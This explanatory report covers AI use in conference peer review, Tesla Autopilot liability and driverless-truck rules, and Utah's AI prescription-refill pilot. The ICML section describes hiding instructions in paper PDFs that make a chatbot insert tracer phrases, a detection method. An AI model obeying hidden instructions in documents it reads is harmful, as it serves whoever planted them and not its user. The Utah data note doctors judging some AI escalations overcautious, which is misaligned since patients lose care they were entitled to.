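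ICML banned AI in reviewing outright in 2025, then offered two policies for 2026. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use AI, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or write it. Both policies held reviewers responsible for the full content of their reviews, so ICML combined responsibility with a ban.

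ICML 2026 offered a choice of policies because its community was split. In a small survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred the no-AI policy and about 30% strongly preferred the limited-use one, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. Authors could insist on no-AI reviewers only if they were willing to review without AI themselves. The organizers knew that allowing AI to polish reviews ruled out some detection tools.

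### How hidden phrases caught reviewers

Ordinary AI detectors rely on writing style, which makes them risky as evidence. ICML received roughly 53,000 reviews under its no-AI policy. If all of them were honest, a detector that wrongly flags one honest review in 1,000 would lead to about 53 false accusations. The same people would tend to be accused every year, because some people write like a chatbot.

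ICML used a method adapted from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that a person would not see but a chatbot would read, telling it to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF and pasted the chatbot's answer into the review form, the submitted review usually contained both phrases.

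Because the phrases are drawn at random, the protection against false accusations does not depend on anyone's writing style. Suppose an honest review contains eight of the 170,000 phrases in the dictionary. The chance that a single randomly drawn phrase is among them is 8 in 170,000, which would produce two or three false accusations across 53,000 such reviews. The chance that two randomly drawn phrases are both among the eight is about 1 in 516 million, so the chance of even one false accusation across the same number of reviews is about 1 in 10,000. That matches the figure the organizers calculated for their actual reviews. They also checked every flagged review by hand, in case a reviewer had spotted the hidden instruction and was mentioning it.

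The method misses far more AI-written reviews than it wrongly flags human-written ones. In tests by Rao and colleagues on earlier AI models, a made-up citation requested in hidden white text appeared in 98.6% of AI reviews, and more than 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another AI had paraphrased them. In ICML's tests of newer models, the method worked more than 80% of the time for most of them. But a reviewer can edit the phrases out, or ask a chatbot for help without uploading the file. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

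Even so, it flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. ICML deleted those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers (398 people) had broken the rule. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used AI in more than half of their reviews, and ICML removed them from the pool.

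### How much AI the ban kept out

The 795 flagged reviews are about 1.5% of the 53,000 written under ICML's no-AI policy. If the test catches 80% of reviews pasted more or less straight from a chatbot, there were about 1,000 such reviews. The same test flagged 2.9% of the 34,000 reviews written under the limited-use policy, but ICML took no action on those.

The best estimate for ICLR comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Pangram, which sells an AI detector, classed 15,899 ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated and found some use of AI in more than half. As a check, the company ran the detector on reviews from 2022, and it misclassified none as fully AI-generated. A reviewer who wrote unaided is therefore unlikely to be in the 21%, but one who had a chatbot rewrite a draft might be, since detectors often class text polished by AI as AI-written. The blog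 post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* adds that the detector seems to have missed some obviously AI-written reviews.

The 1.5% and 21% figures do not show that the ban was about fourteen times as effective as holding reviewers responsible. Hidden phrases catch people who upload a PDF and paste the answer, while Pangram's detector tests for AI text however it got into the review. The two groups of reviewers also differ, because nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to work under ICML's ban.

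A fairer comparison uses Pangram's detector at both conferences. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran it on a sample of ICML reviews for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a study done with ICML's organizers. The table shows the share of reviews the detector classed as human-written.

| What the reviewer wanted | Policy ICML assigned | Classed as human-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | No AI | 59.0% |
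| Either | No AI | 47.4% |
| Either | Limited use | 37.0% |
| Limited use | Limited use | 29.0% |

Even among ICML reviewers who had asked to work without AI, about four in ten reviews contained text that looked AI-written, compared with more than half at ICLR. The gap is much smaller than in the headline figures, and ICML's reviews came a few months later, when more people were presumably using AI.

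Reviewers' preferences mattered about as much as the rule. Under the no-AI policy, Pangram classed 59.0% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who wanted no AI, and 47.4% among willing reviewers. To separate the two effects, ICML randomly assigned some of the willing reviewers to a policy. Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written in the no-AI group and 35.4% in the limited-use group. The ban therefore changed about one review in eight, and compliance was still far from complete.

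Reviewers' own accounts are more favorable. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of those under the no-AI policy said they had used AI, compared with 91.5% under the limited-use policy. The true figure for the ban is probably higher, because the survey left out reviewers ICML had caught and drew a disproportionate number with top ratings. Limits on particular uses did no better, with 36.5% of limited-use reviewers admitting at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's weaknesses. One admitted being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment."

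Papers that ICML randomly moved to the no-AI policy had a 27.0% chance of acceptance, against 26.5% for the others, and nearly identical scores. Kim and colleagues argue that reviewers ignoring the rules cannot fully explain this, since the policy did change how much AI they used. But if it changed AI use in only one review in eight, the comparison would greatly understate any effect of AI on a reviewer's scores. By a rough calculation, AI could then shift a score by up to half a point on the six-point scale and still fit the data. If the survey's compliance figures are right, the limit is closer to a tenth of a point.

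### Punishing quickly and in public

ICML's penalty was large and arrived within the same review cycle. A reviewer who broke the rule to save a few hours could lose a paper that had taken months of work. The 506 flagged reviewers were about 4.6% of those under the ban. If the survey figure holds for everyone else, ICML caught roughly one rule-breaker in six. By comparison, the invented firm's regulator needed to punish only 0.2% of breaches.

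Given those numbers, a reviewer weighing the risks and benefits would have complied, so many reviewers probably did not expect ICML to enforce its rule. ICML had warned them that breaking it could get their own papers rejected, but conferences have mostly trusted reviewers to follow such rules voluntarily, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) points out. Others told Kim and colleagues that they were overloaded or unsure what the rules allowed. The rejections may make ICML's next ban more credible, but the survey and the experiment cover only the year in which reviewers had not yet seen anyone punished.

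Publicity also weakens this kind of ban by teaching people how to avoid detection. Some survey respondents praised the hidden phrases but called them "already obsolete". Courts don't have this problem, because even lawyers who know exactly how judges find invented cases can avoid being caught only by checking their citations.

Responsibility for a poor review is harder to enforce quickly, because someone has to read the paper to know that the review is poor. Emi relays the economist Alex Imas's argument that verifying an AI review takes as much work as writing one. Authors have a reason to read their reviews closely, and ICLR asked them to report bad ones. But Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and few authors will report a review that overrates their paper.

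ICLR could act faster where a breach was easy to prove. It searched submissions for references to papers that don't exist, had at least three people check each flagged paper, and rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference. This is similar to what courts do, and neither approach catches work that has no invented references but that nobody thought about.

Quick penalties also harm people who did nothing wrong. When ICML rejected 497 papers, the flagged reviewers' co-authors lost their submissions too, some of which had already received all their reviews. Another 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers with an active submission, so ICML had no paper to reject, which left them in much the same position as a defendant who cannot pay. Nihar Shah, who helped design the method, told The Transmitter (2026) that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it, but the same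 article reports that other scientists object to hidden prompts.

Courts can base the penalty partly on how candid the signer is afterward, which gives lawyers a reason to own up. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less had she been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit said something similar about the lawyers it suspended. ICML thanked reviewers who admitted their breaches but announced no lighter penalty for them.

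Several respondents to the ICML survey suggested that conferences supply their own AI tool and log how reviewers use it. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, is experimenting with such a tool. Logs could show whether a reviewer asked for an explanation of a theorem or for a finished review, which neither hidden phrases nor style detectors can establish. A reviewer who wanted a finished review could still get one from another chatbot.

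## Road vehicles: the supervising driver and California's ban on driverless trucks

The driver of a partly automated car is in much the same position as a lawyer who signs a brief written by a chatbot. Software does most of the work, and the law holds the person responsible when it goes wrong. But a car can record whether its driver is paying attention, and a lapse of a few seconds on the road can kill someone.

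Engineers classify vehicles by how much of the driving is automated. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains legally in charge. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions and alerts a person to take over when it can't handle the situation. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, despite its name, and Tesla instructs drivers to use it only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic.

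### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

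McGee bore much of the blame. He was using Autopilot on a two-lane road unsuited to it, and he had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph speed limit. He settled with Angulo and with Benavides's family for an undisclosed sum. They argued that Tesla was liable because the car had let him stop paying attention.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla's cars measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which owners learned to fake by wedging an orange or a water bottle into it. A driver who ignored the car's warnings got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off until the driver put the car into park and back into drive. McGee got 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout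 would have prevented the crash.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot work on a road it was not designed for. They pointed to Tesla's marketing to support a claim for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. A 2016 video, which Tesla had staged, told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." This is almost exactly what Brennan-Marquez and colleagues meant by skeuomorphic humanity, where a person only appears to be in control.

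In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The victims' losses came to about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the award in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and, if the court won't overturn the verdict, want it to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would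 reduce the total award to about $170 million.

### Did Autopilot make McGee careless?

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out business groups' case against the verdict. The plaintiffs said the car lacked three technologies: geofencing to disable Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The brief argues that none of these was standard in 2019 and that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it. The brief also calls the verdict an "innovation tax" because it punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding others.

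This argument has some merit. If McGee had done the same thing in a car with no driver assistance, its maker would almost certainly owe nothing, so the verdict makes sense only if Autopilot changed what McGee did. Drivers drop phones in ordinary cars too, but most know that a car with nobody steering it will soon leave the road. After a system has steered well for three months, its owner has reason to think a few seconds of inattention won't matter. This is automation bias, and the 23 strikeouts suggest it had been building for some time.

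The argument that better monitoring would have helped is weaker for the final seconds, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and overriding the system. The longer lockout seems the strongest of the plaintiffs' proposals, because it needed no new hardware and would have kept Autopilot off for the rest of that drive.

### What the split does to drivers and to Tesla

McGee's share of the losses was about $86 million. Few drivers have nearly that much money or insurance, so the size of the share can have little effect on how carefully they drive. The risk of dying also gives drivers a much better reason to watch the road. If that risk did not keep McGee watching, a larger legal bill probably would not have either.

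Tesla can pay damages, and it can also influence the driver's attention, for example by changing its software to lock inattentive drivers out for longer. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, liability for the developer weakens the user's checking, but the developer in that model can only make the system more accurate. A carmaker can also monitor drivers and withdraw the system from anyone who stops watching. A finding that poor monitoring is a design defect therefore puts pressure on the company best placed to keep the driver involved.

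That pressure is weaker than the size of the award suggests. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that in most American states, someone who is mostly to blame for their own injury collects nothing. If McGee had died in the crash and his family had sued under such a rule, the same 67–33 split would have cost Tesla nothing. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla blameless.

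Since the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla has settled several cases before they reached a jury. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Model S, travelling at about 70 mph with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck parked across a California highway. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and had let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead. Tesla settled the case in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A settlement costs the company money, but it leaves the public and other carmakers without a jury's view of the design.

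Tesla also has an interest in changing the law. A bill in Florida would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* notes that the bill died in committee in March 2026 but that its sponsor can file it again. A lobbying firm that represents Tesla in the state capital had recently begun working on this subject.

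### When the company accepts the liability

A supervising driver helps a carmaker because the driver may prevent a crash and takes most of the blame if one happens anyway. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this shift of blame. An operator of driverless vehicles gets neither benefit, since nobody is at the wheel.

California's rules make the manufacturer, rather than a driver, answerable for a driverless car. Under regulations adopted in April 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law send a notice to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must answer calls from firefighters and police within 30 seconds, and must get its vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. It must also report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. The state can limit the size of its fleet, where it operates, and how fast its vehicles travel, according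 to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Driverless cars still rely on remote drivers and remote assistants, who must meet licensing and training standards. But a remote assistant who helps a stuck vehicle does not make the thousands of small decisions that the vehicle makes between calls.

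These duties are demanding, and some are stricter than those a human driver faces, but none gives the company a reason to put a driver back in the vehicle. Like the hypothetical insurance firm, the company will keep a person only if the harm that person prevents would cost it more than their wages.

Suppose a heavy truck's driver costs 80 cents a mile, or $80 million over 100 million miles. Suppose also that trucks with a driver have 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance, roughly the American average, and that removing the driver would double the number. Leaving lesser crashes aside, the company saves money by removing the driver unless each fatal crash costs it more than $53 million. The company would keep its drivers if every jury awarded as much as the one in *Benavides*, but few do. If the software were safer than the driver, higher awards would instead give the company more reason to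 remove the driver.

Verdicts like *Benavides* may therefore speed up the removal of drivers, because the more juries still blame a company when a driver was present, the less that driver protects it. Tesla is already expanding a robotaxi business that aims to do without drivers.

Changing a legal definition can have the same effect. In 2026, the Missouri House approved a bill that would have allowed fully driverless cars and trucks. Jacob Hummel, president of the state's AFL-CIO labor federation, objected that calling the automated system the "driver" removed the need for a licensed human (Land Line, *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs*, 2026).

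### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which sets the rules for suing the makers of defective products, replaces one from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so courts will probably not decide many cases under it for some years. Member states put it into effect through their own laws.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it inside a car or on its own. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The maker stays liable for defects that its later updates introduce, and for failing to supply the updates needed to keep the product safe.

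A victim must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, though not carelessness. The directive makes this proof easier. If a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If the case is so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

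These rules would have mattered in *Benavides*. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it. The trial judge penalized the company for "willful" violations. A European court could have presumed a defect. The directive's preamble also gives a user's lack of concentration as an example of foreseeable misuse, which would have made it harder for Tesla to rely on McGee's distraction as a defense.

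The directive differs from Florida law most sharply in how it treats the driver's share of the fault. Under the directive, a maker cannot reduce what it owes a bystander because somebody else, such as the driver, was also at fault. The table shows what a maker would owe if the victim lost $10 million and the court assigned the driver 67% of the fault.

| Victim | United States | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
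| Bystander | $3.3 million under the rule in *Benavides*, plus any punitive damages | $10 million, though the maker can try to recover part of it from the driver |
| Driver | Nothing in most states | Less than $10 million, and possibly nothing |

European makers therefore have a stronger reason than American ones to prevent inattention that endangers other people, at least where punitive damages are unlikely. They also gain less from having a driver to blame. The directive doesn't require a car to have a driver; traffic law still governs that.

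### California's ban on heavy driverless trucks

A state can use traffic law to require a human driver. In 2012 the California legislature directed the DMV to write rules for autonomous vehicles. The department allowed companies to test driverless cars from 2018, but its rules kept autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more off public roads. The ban covered vehicles from large delivery vans to 80,000-pound tractor-trailers. Texas and Arizona let companies test and deploy these heavier vehicles.

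The ban worked while it lasted because trucks are easy to spot and have to stop at weigh stations, and the companies that build autonomous trucks need state permits to operate. A Texan truck driving from Los Angeles to Sacramento had to follow the same rule as a Californian one, so the competitive pressure was mainly on the state government, which could change the rule.

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which represents many truck drivers, saw this danger early and tried to have a human driver required by law. Assembly Bill 316, which the legislature passed in September 2023, would have required a human safety driver in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate 250,000 jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). Technology companies, Silicon Valley lobbyists and business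 groups opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that existing rules governed the technology "sufficiently" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023).

The legislature tried again in 2024 with Assembly Bill 2286, the version that most clearly shows what the union wanted. The bill would have required the DMV to report on safety and jobs, and the legislature to hold a hearing on the report. Nobody could then have put a heavy truck into service without a human aboard until at least a year after the hearing, and only with the express approval of the legislature and the governor, according to a California Assembly analysis. The decision to remove the driver would have passed from a state agency to elected politicians.

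One day after the legislature passed the bill, the DMV published draft rules that would allow driverless trucks, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Newsom then vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which the state's air pollution agency, CARB, reproduces, he noted that 35 jurisdictions allowed testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state to actively prohibit them.

### The rules of April 28, 2026

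The new rules replaced the ban with a series of permits. A company must test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 500,000 without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. In each phase, at least 100,000 miles must be on California's public roads, and the rest can come from other states with comparable conditions. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

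Driverless trucks still may not carry hazardous materials that require warning placards, bulk liquids, oversize loads or household moves. Cannon (2026) reports in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* that they must also stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between freight sites. The much stricter 2024 draft would have limited the trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 mph.

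Ten trucks driving 500 miles a day would reach the mileage threshold for a phase in 100 days. The required mileage is also too low to show much about the risk of fatal crashes. At the average rate of 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a truck would be expected to have 0.015 in a million miles. A truck ten times as dangerous would still have an 86% chance of completing the whole million without a fatal crash. Minor crashes, hard braking and system failures are common enough to be more informative, and the DMV collects data on them.

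### Why California gave way

*Competition between states.* Companies gained their experience with driverless trucks outside California. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, began driverless daytime trips on the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 and later added night trips (Jenkins 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). Cannon writes that California lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona even though several of the industry's companies are based in California.

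That loss was limited. In FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*, Earl Adams Jr., an executive at the autonomous truck company PlusAI and a former federal trucking official, played down talk of a rush to California, since many of the companies already have their headquarters there. He thought the real gain was long routes from Texas to California, on which a driverless truck does not have to stop for the rest that human drivers legally need. A state that bans such trucks breaks the route at its border, and it loses more from the ban as its neighbors open their roads.

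Adams recalled that California regulators already knew in 2021, before the Teamsters' bills and Aurora's service in Texas, that they would have to write rules for commercial vehicles. Adams, whose employer wanted the rules, considers "ban" a strong word for what was mostly slow rulemaking, but the DMV itself announced that it had removed a "prohibition." Other states' example probably affected how quickly the DMV acted and how generous its rules were more than whether it acted.

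Opponents of the 2023 bill pointed out that self-driving cars had caused few serious accidents compared with human drivers. But those were mostly light vehicles in cities, and their record does not show how a loaded tractor-trailer behaves on a highway. Nobody could collect that evidence on California's roads while the ban stood. Under the new rules, companies are to produce it as they go, so it can't have been the main reason for lifting the ban. The DMV's phased permits are a sensible way to learn, but the Teamsters' 2024 bill would have allowed the same learning with a person on board.

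Both sides lobbied hard. The Teamsters won large majorities in the legislature, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bills, as the industry wanted. Nobody outside his office can say how much the industry's lobbying influenced him, since he might have vetoed them anyway to protect a technology sector he has praised throughout. Public opinion does not explain the vetoes, since the Teamsters (2026) cite a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human in every self-driving truck.

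The ban's legal form probably mattered as much as any of these factors. Because it was an agency rule, the DMV could end it without a vote in the legislature, where the Teamsters were strongest. The union had spent two years trying to put the ban into statute.

In August 2026 the Teamsters sued the DMV. The union says the department used a shortened process meant for rules with an economic effect of less than $50 million in the first year, and that the department claimed the trucks would not eliminate a single job. In its complaint, the union estimates that more than 200,000 jobs will eventually be at risk, according to the Missoula Current. Days later, Aurora and Kodiak, another developer, received the first permits to test trucks with safety drivers (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

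### Laws requiring a human driver in 2026

None of the human-driver bills that Jenkins surveyed in August 2026 had become law. Colorado came closest. Its House passed a bill 59 to 4 and its Senate 27 to 8, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on May 28, as he had a similar bill in 2025. He argued that driver error is the leading cause of accidents and pointed to "exciting progress" in Texas and Arizona, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Gov. Polis vetoes first bills of the Colorado session* (2026). Both votes exceeded the two-thirds that an override requires, but the legislature had finished its session before the veto.

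The bill had strong penalties. The first offense would have cost $1,000 and each further one twice as much as the last, so a company's first 20 driverless trips could have cost it more than $1 billion. The requirements for the person on board were weaker. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026), someone with a commercial license had to be in the vehicle, monitor its driving and intervene if necessary, but had to sit in the driver's seat only when the truck carried hazardous materials. A person in the passenger seat could hardly take the wheel in time. Someone in the driver's seat would still have had McGee's job for hours at a stretch, and the bill summary mentions no check on whether they were watching.

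Alaska's House unanimously passed a bill requiring human drivers, but it stalled in the Senate. An Iowa bill on hazardous shipments and an Alabama bill on oversized loads also failed. California's exclusion of hazardous, oversize and bulk liquid loads from driverless operation now does more to keep human drivers in trucks than any of these bills, but the DMV can lift it as easily as it lifted the wider ban.

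The unions have had more success blocking bills than passing them. By May 2026, labor groups had blocked bills favorable to autonomous vehicle developers in at least eight states, including New York and Virginia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Where existing traffic law requires a driver, blocking such a bill keeps that requirement in place without a new statute.

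Congress could override state requirements for human drivers in commercial vehicles. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, has proposed this, and parts of his proposal are in a transportation funding bill that a House committee has approved. California may also reverse itself. Xavier Becerra, who won the governor's race in November 2026, has promised to undo the heavy-truck rules, according to the Teamsters. The DMV took 20 months to get from its first draft to the final version, so driverless trucks could be in service before a repeal through the same process is finished.

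## Professional licensing: AI prescriptions in Utah and AI therapy in Illinois

State and federal laws already limited prescribing to licensed professionals, and American medicine has relied on such laws for more than a century, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). States therefore did not need a new rule to stop software from prescribing drugs, whereas California had to write one to keep driverless trucks off its roads.

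Anyone who prescribes a drug without a license breaks the law, even if it was the right drug and the patient recovered. Unlike a patient suing for malpractice, the state does not have to prove an injury. Licenses go to people who have passed exams and trained under supervision, so software can't hold one, however accurate it is. Licensing law therefore works as a ban on delegation to AI.

The ban covers only the reserved act, so a doctor may let software do everything except authorize the prescription. Since 2025, Utah has suspended the ban for some prescription refills, while Illinois has tightened its own for talk therapy.

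### What Utah agreed not to enforce

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service, proposed automating prescription refills. The two sides signed an agreement in October 2025, and on January 6, 2026, the state announced the program as the first in the country to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

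Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Utah's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It also will not discipline the doctors whose names appear on those renewals, provided that they only lend their names and never deal with the patient directly. The agreement also excuses Doctronic from the usual telehealth duty to keep each patient's medical record and make it available to them.

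Utah's promise not to discipline the named doctor undercuts the usual reason for naming one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every refill carries a licensed physician's name so that a practitioner is accountable for it, and the licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched." But in the signed agreement, the state gave up its power to discipline that physician for doing nothing more than lending a name.

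The remaining pressure is the threat of a lawsuit. The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, and the state requires companies in the program to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions, or to set aside their own money. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but also cites researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who criticized the company's terms of service for denying any physician–patient relationship, capping damages and sending disputes to individual arbitration. The state now bars companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Utah has in effect moved the pressure from a doctor's license to a company's insurance policy, and a company will weigh the cost of claims against the cost of doctors, as the invented insurance firm did.

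A refill costs the patient $4. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. A chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI can send a refill of 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. If not, it passes the case to a Doctronic doctor. A patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

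The program began with 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The list included melatonin, ibuprofen, antidepressants and apixaban, a blood thinner. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. The state later removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

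### From checking every refill to checking one in ten

Under the agreement, doctors would review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any refill reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review the decisions after the refills reached the pharmacy. After that, they would review 5% to 10% of refills each month.

The state has since slowed this down. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after the program has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the state has approved the move. The original drug list has nine classes, such as heart drugs and women's health. If those are the groups, the program needs 2,250 refills before the whole list can leave phase one. Citing company data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026 but the AI completed fewer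 than 600. At most two groups could have reached 250.

The program was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A doctor therefore approved every refill during the months for which results exist, so in a sense the program still obeyed the ban. But Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work." The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and the state has to decide on any extension. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients in November.

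Doctronic wants to reach the later phases because a $4 refill makes commercial sense only if doctors stop reading most of them. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, $4 pays for 72 seconds of it, before any other expense. The company charges $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors.

In phase three the prescription will still carry a physician's name. The state describes such refills as approved by a physician "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system." The physician therefore has formal authority over refills that a licensed professional might never see. Suppose two doctors reading the file would both reject 2% of the refills the AI approves. Among 1,000 refills in a month, 20 would be wrong by that test, and a 10% sample would find two of them on average, after the patients had their pills.

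### The first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes data the state published in May 2026 on the program's first five months. The AI recommended a refill in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for reasons such as a need for new lab work.

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought |
| --- | --- |
| Recommended a refill (72%) | 91% agreed, 9% wanted more information |
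| Passed the case to a doctor (28%) | 69% agreed, 31% thought it overcautious |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. At least one of the two doctors approved the refill in 97% of cases, a figure the company has cited publicly. This figure makes the system look better because second doctors did not review the refills that the first doctor had approved. If second doctors also had doubts about 9% of all recommended refills, and both doctors had doubts about the same 3%, then both would have approved only 85%.

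The State of Utah made a fairer comparison. Its slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, reported that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. That is a reasonable standard for a refill, since there is often no single right answer.

All the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask something, or the patient got an answer wrong, the doctor would probably not have known. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, need regular blood tests. The chatbot asks about tests, but the *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper found nothing in the public materials to show that it can see the results, and noted that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not see.

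In the later figures, both doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 reviewed renewals that raised safety concerns. If those were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate is a little over 2%. Doctronic says that no patient has been harmed, but a doctor checked these refills before they went out, so the state can't tell from this record what would happen without the doctors. Even if 600 unchecked refills caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 200.

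After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit and planned to measure most benefits later. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's data for the state, which partly addresses an early complaint from Stanford that nobody had planned an independent evaluation.

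### The licensing board objects

Doctors on the Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the program from the news. In a letter of April 20, 2026, the board asked the state to suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that each refill requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that a patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

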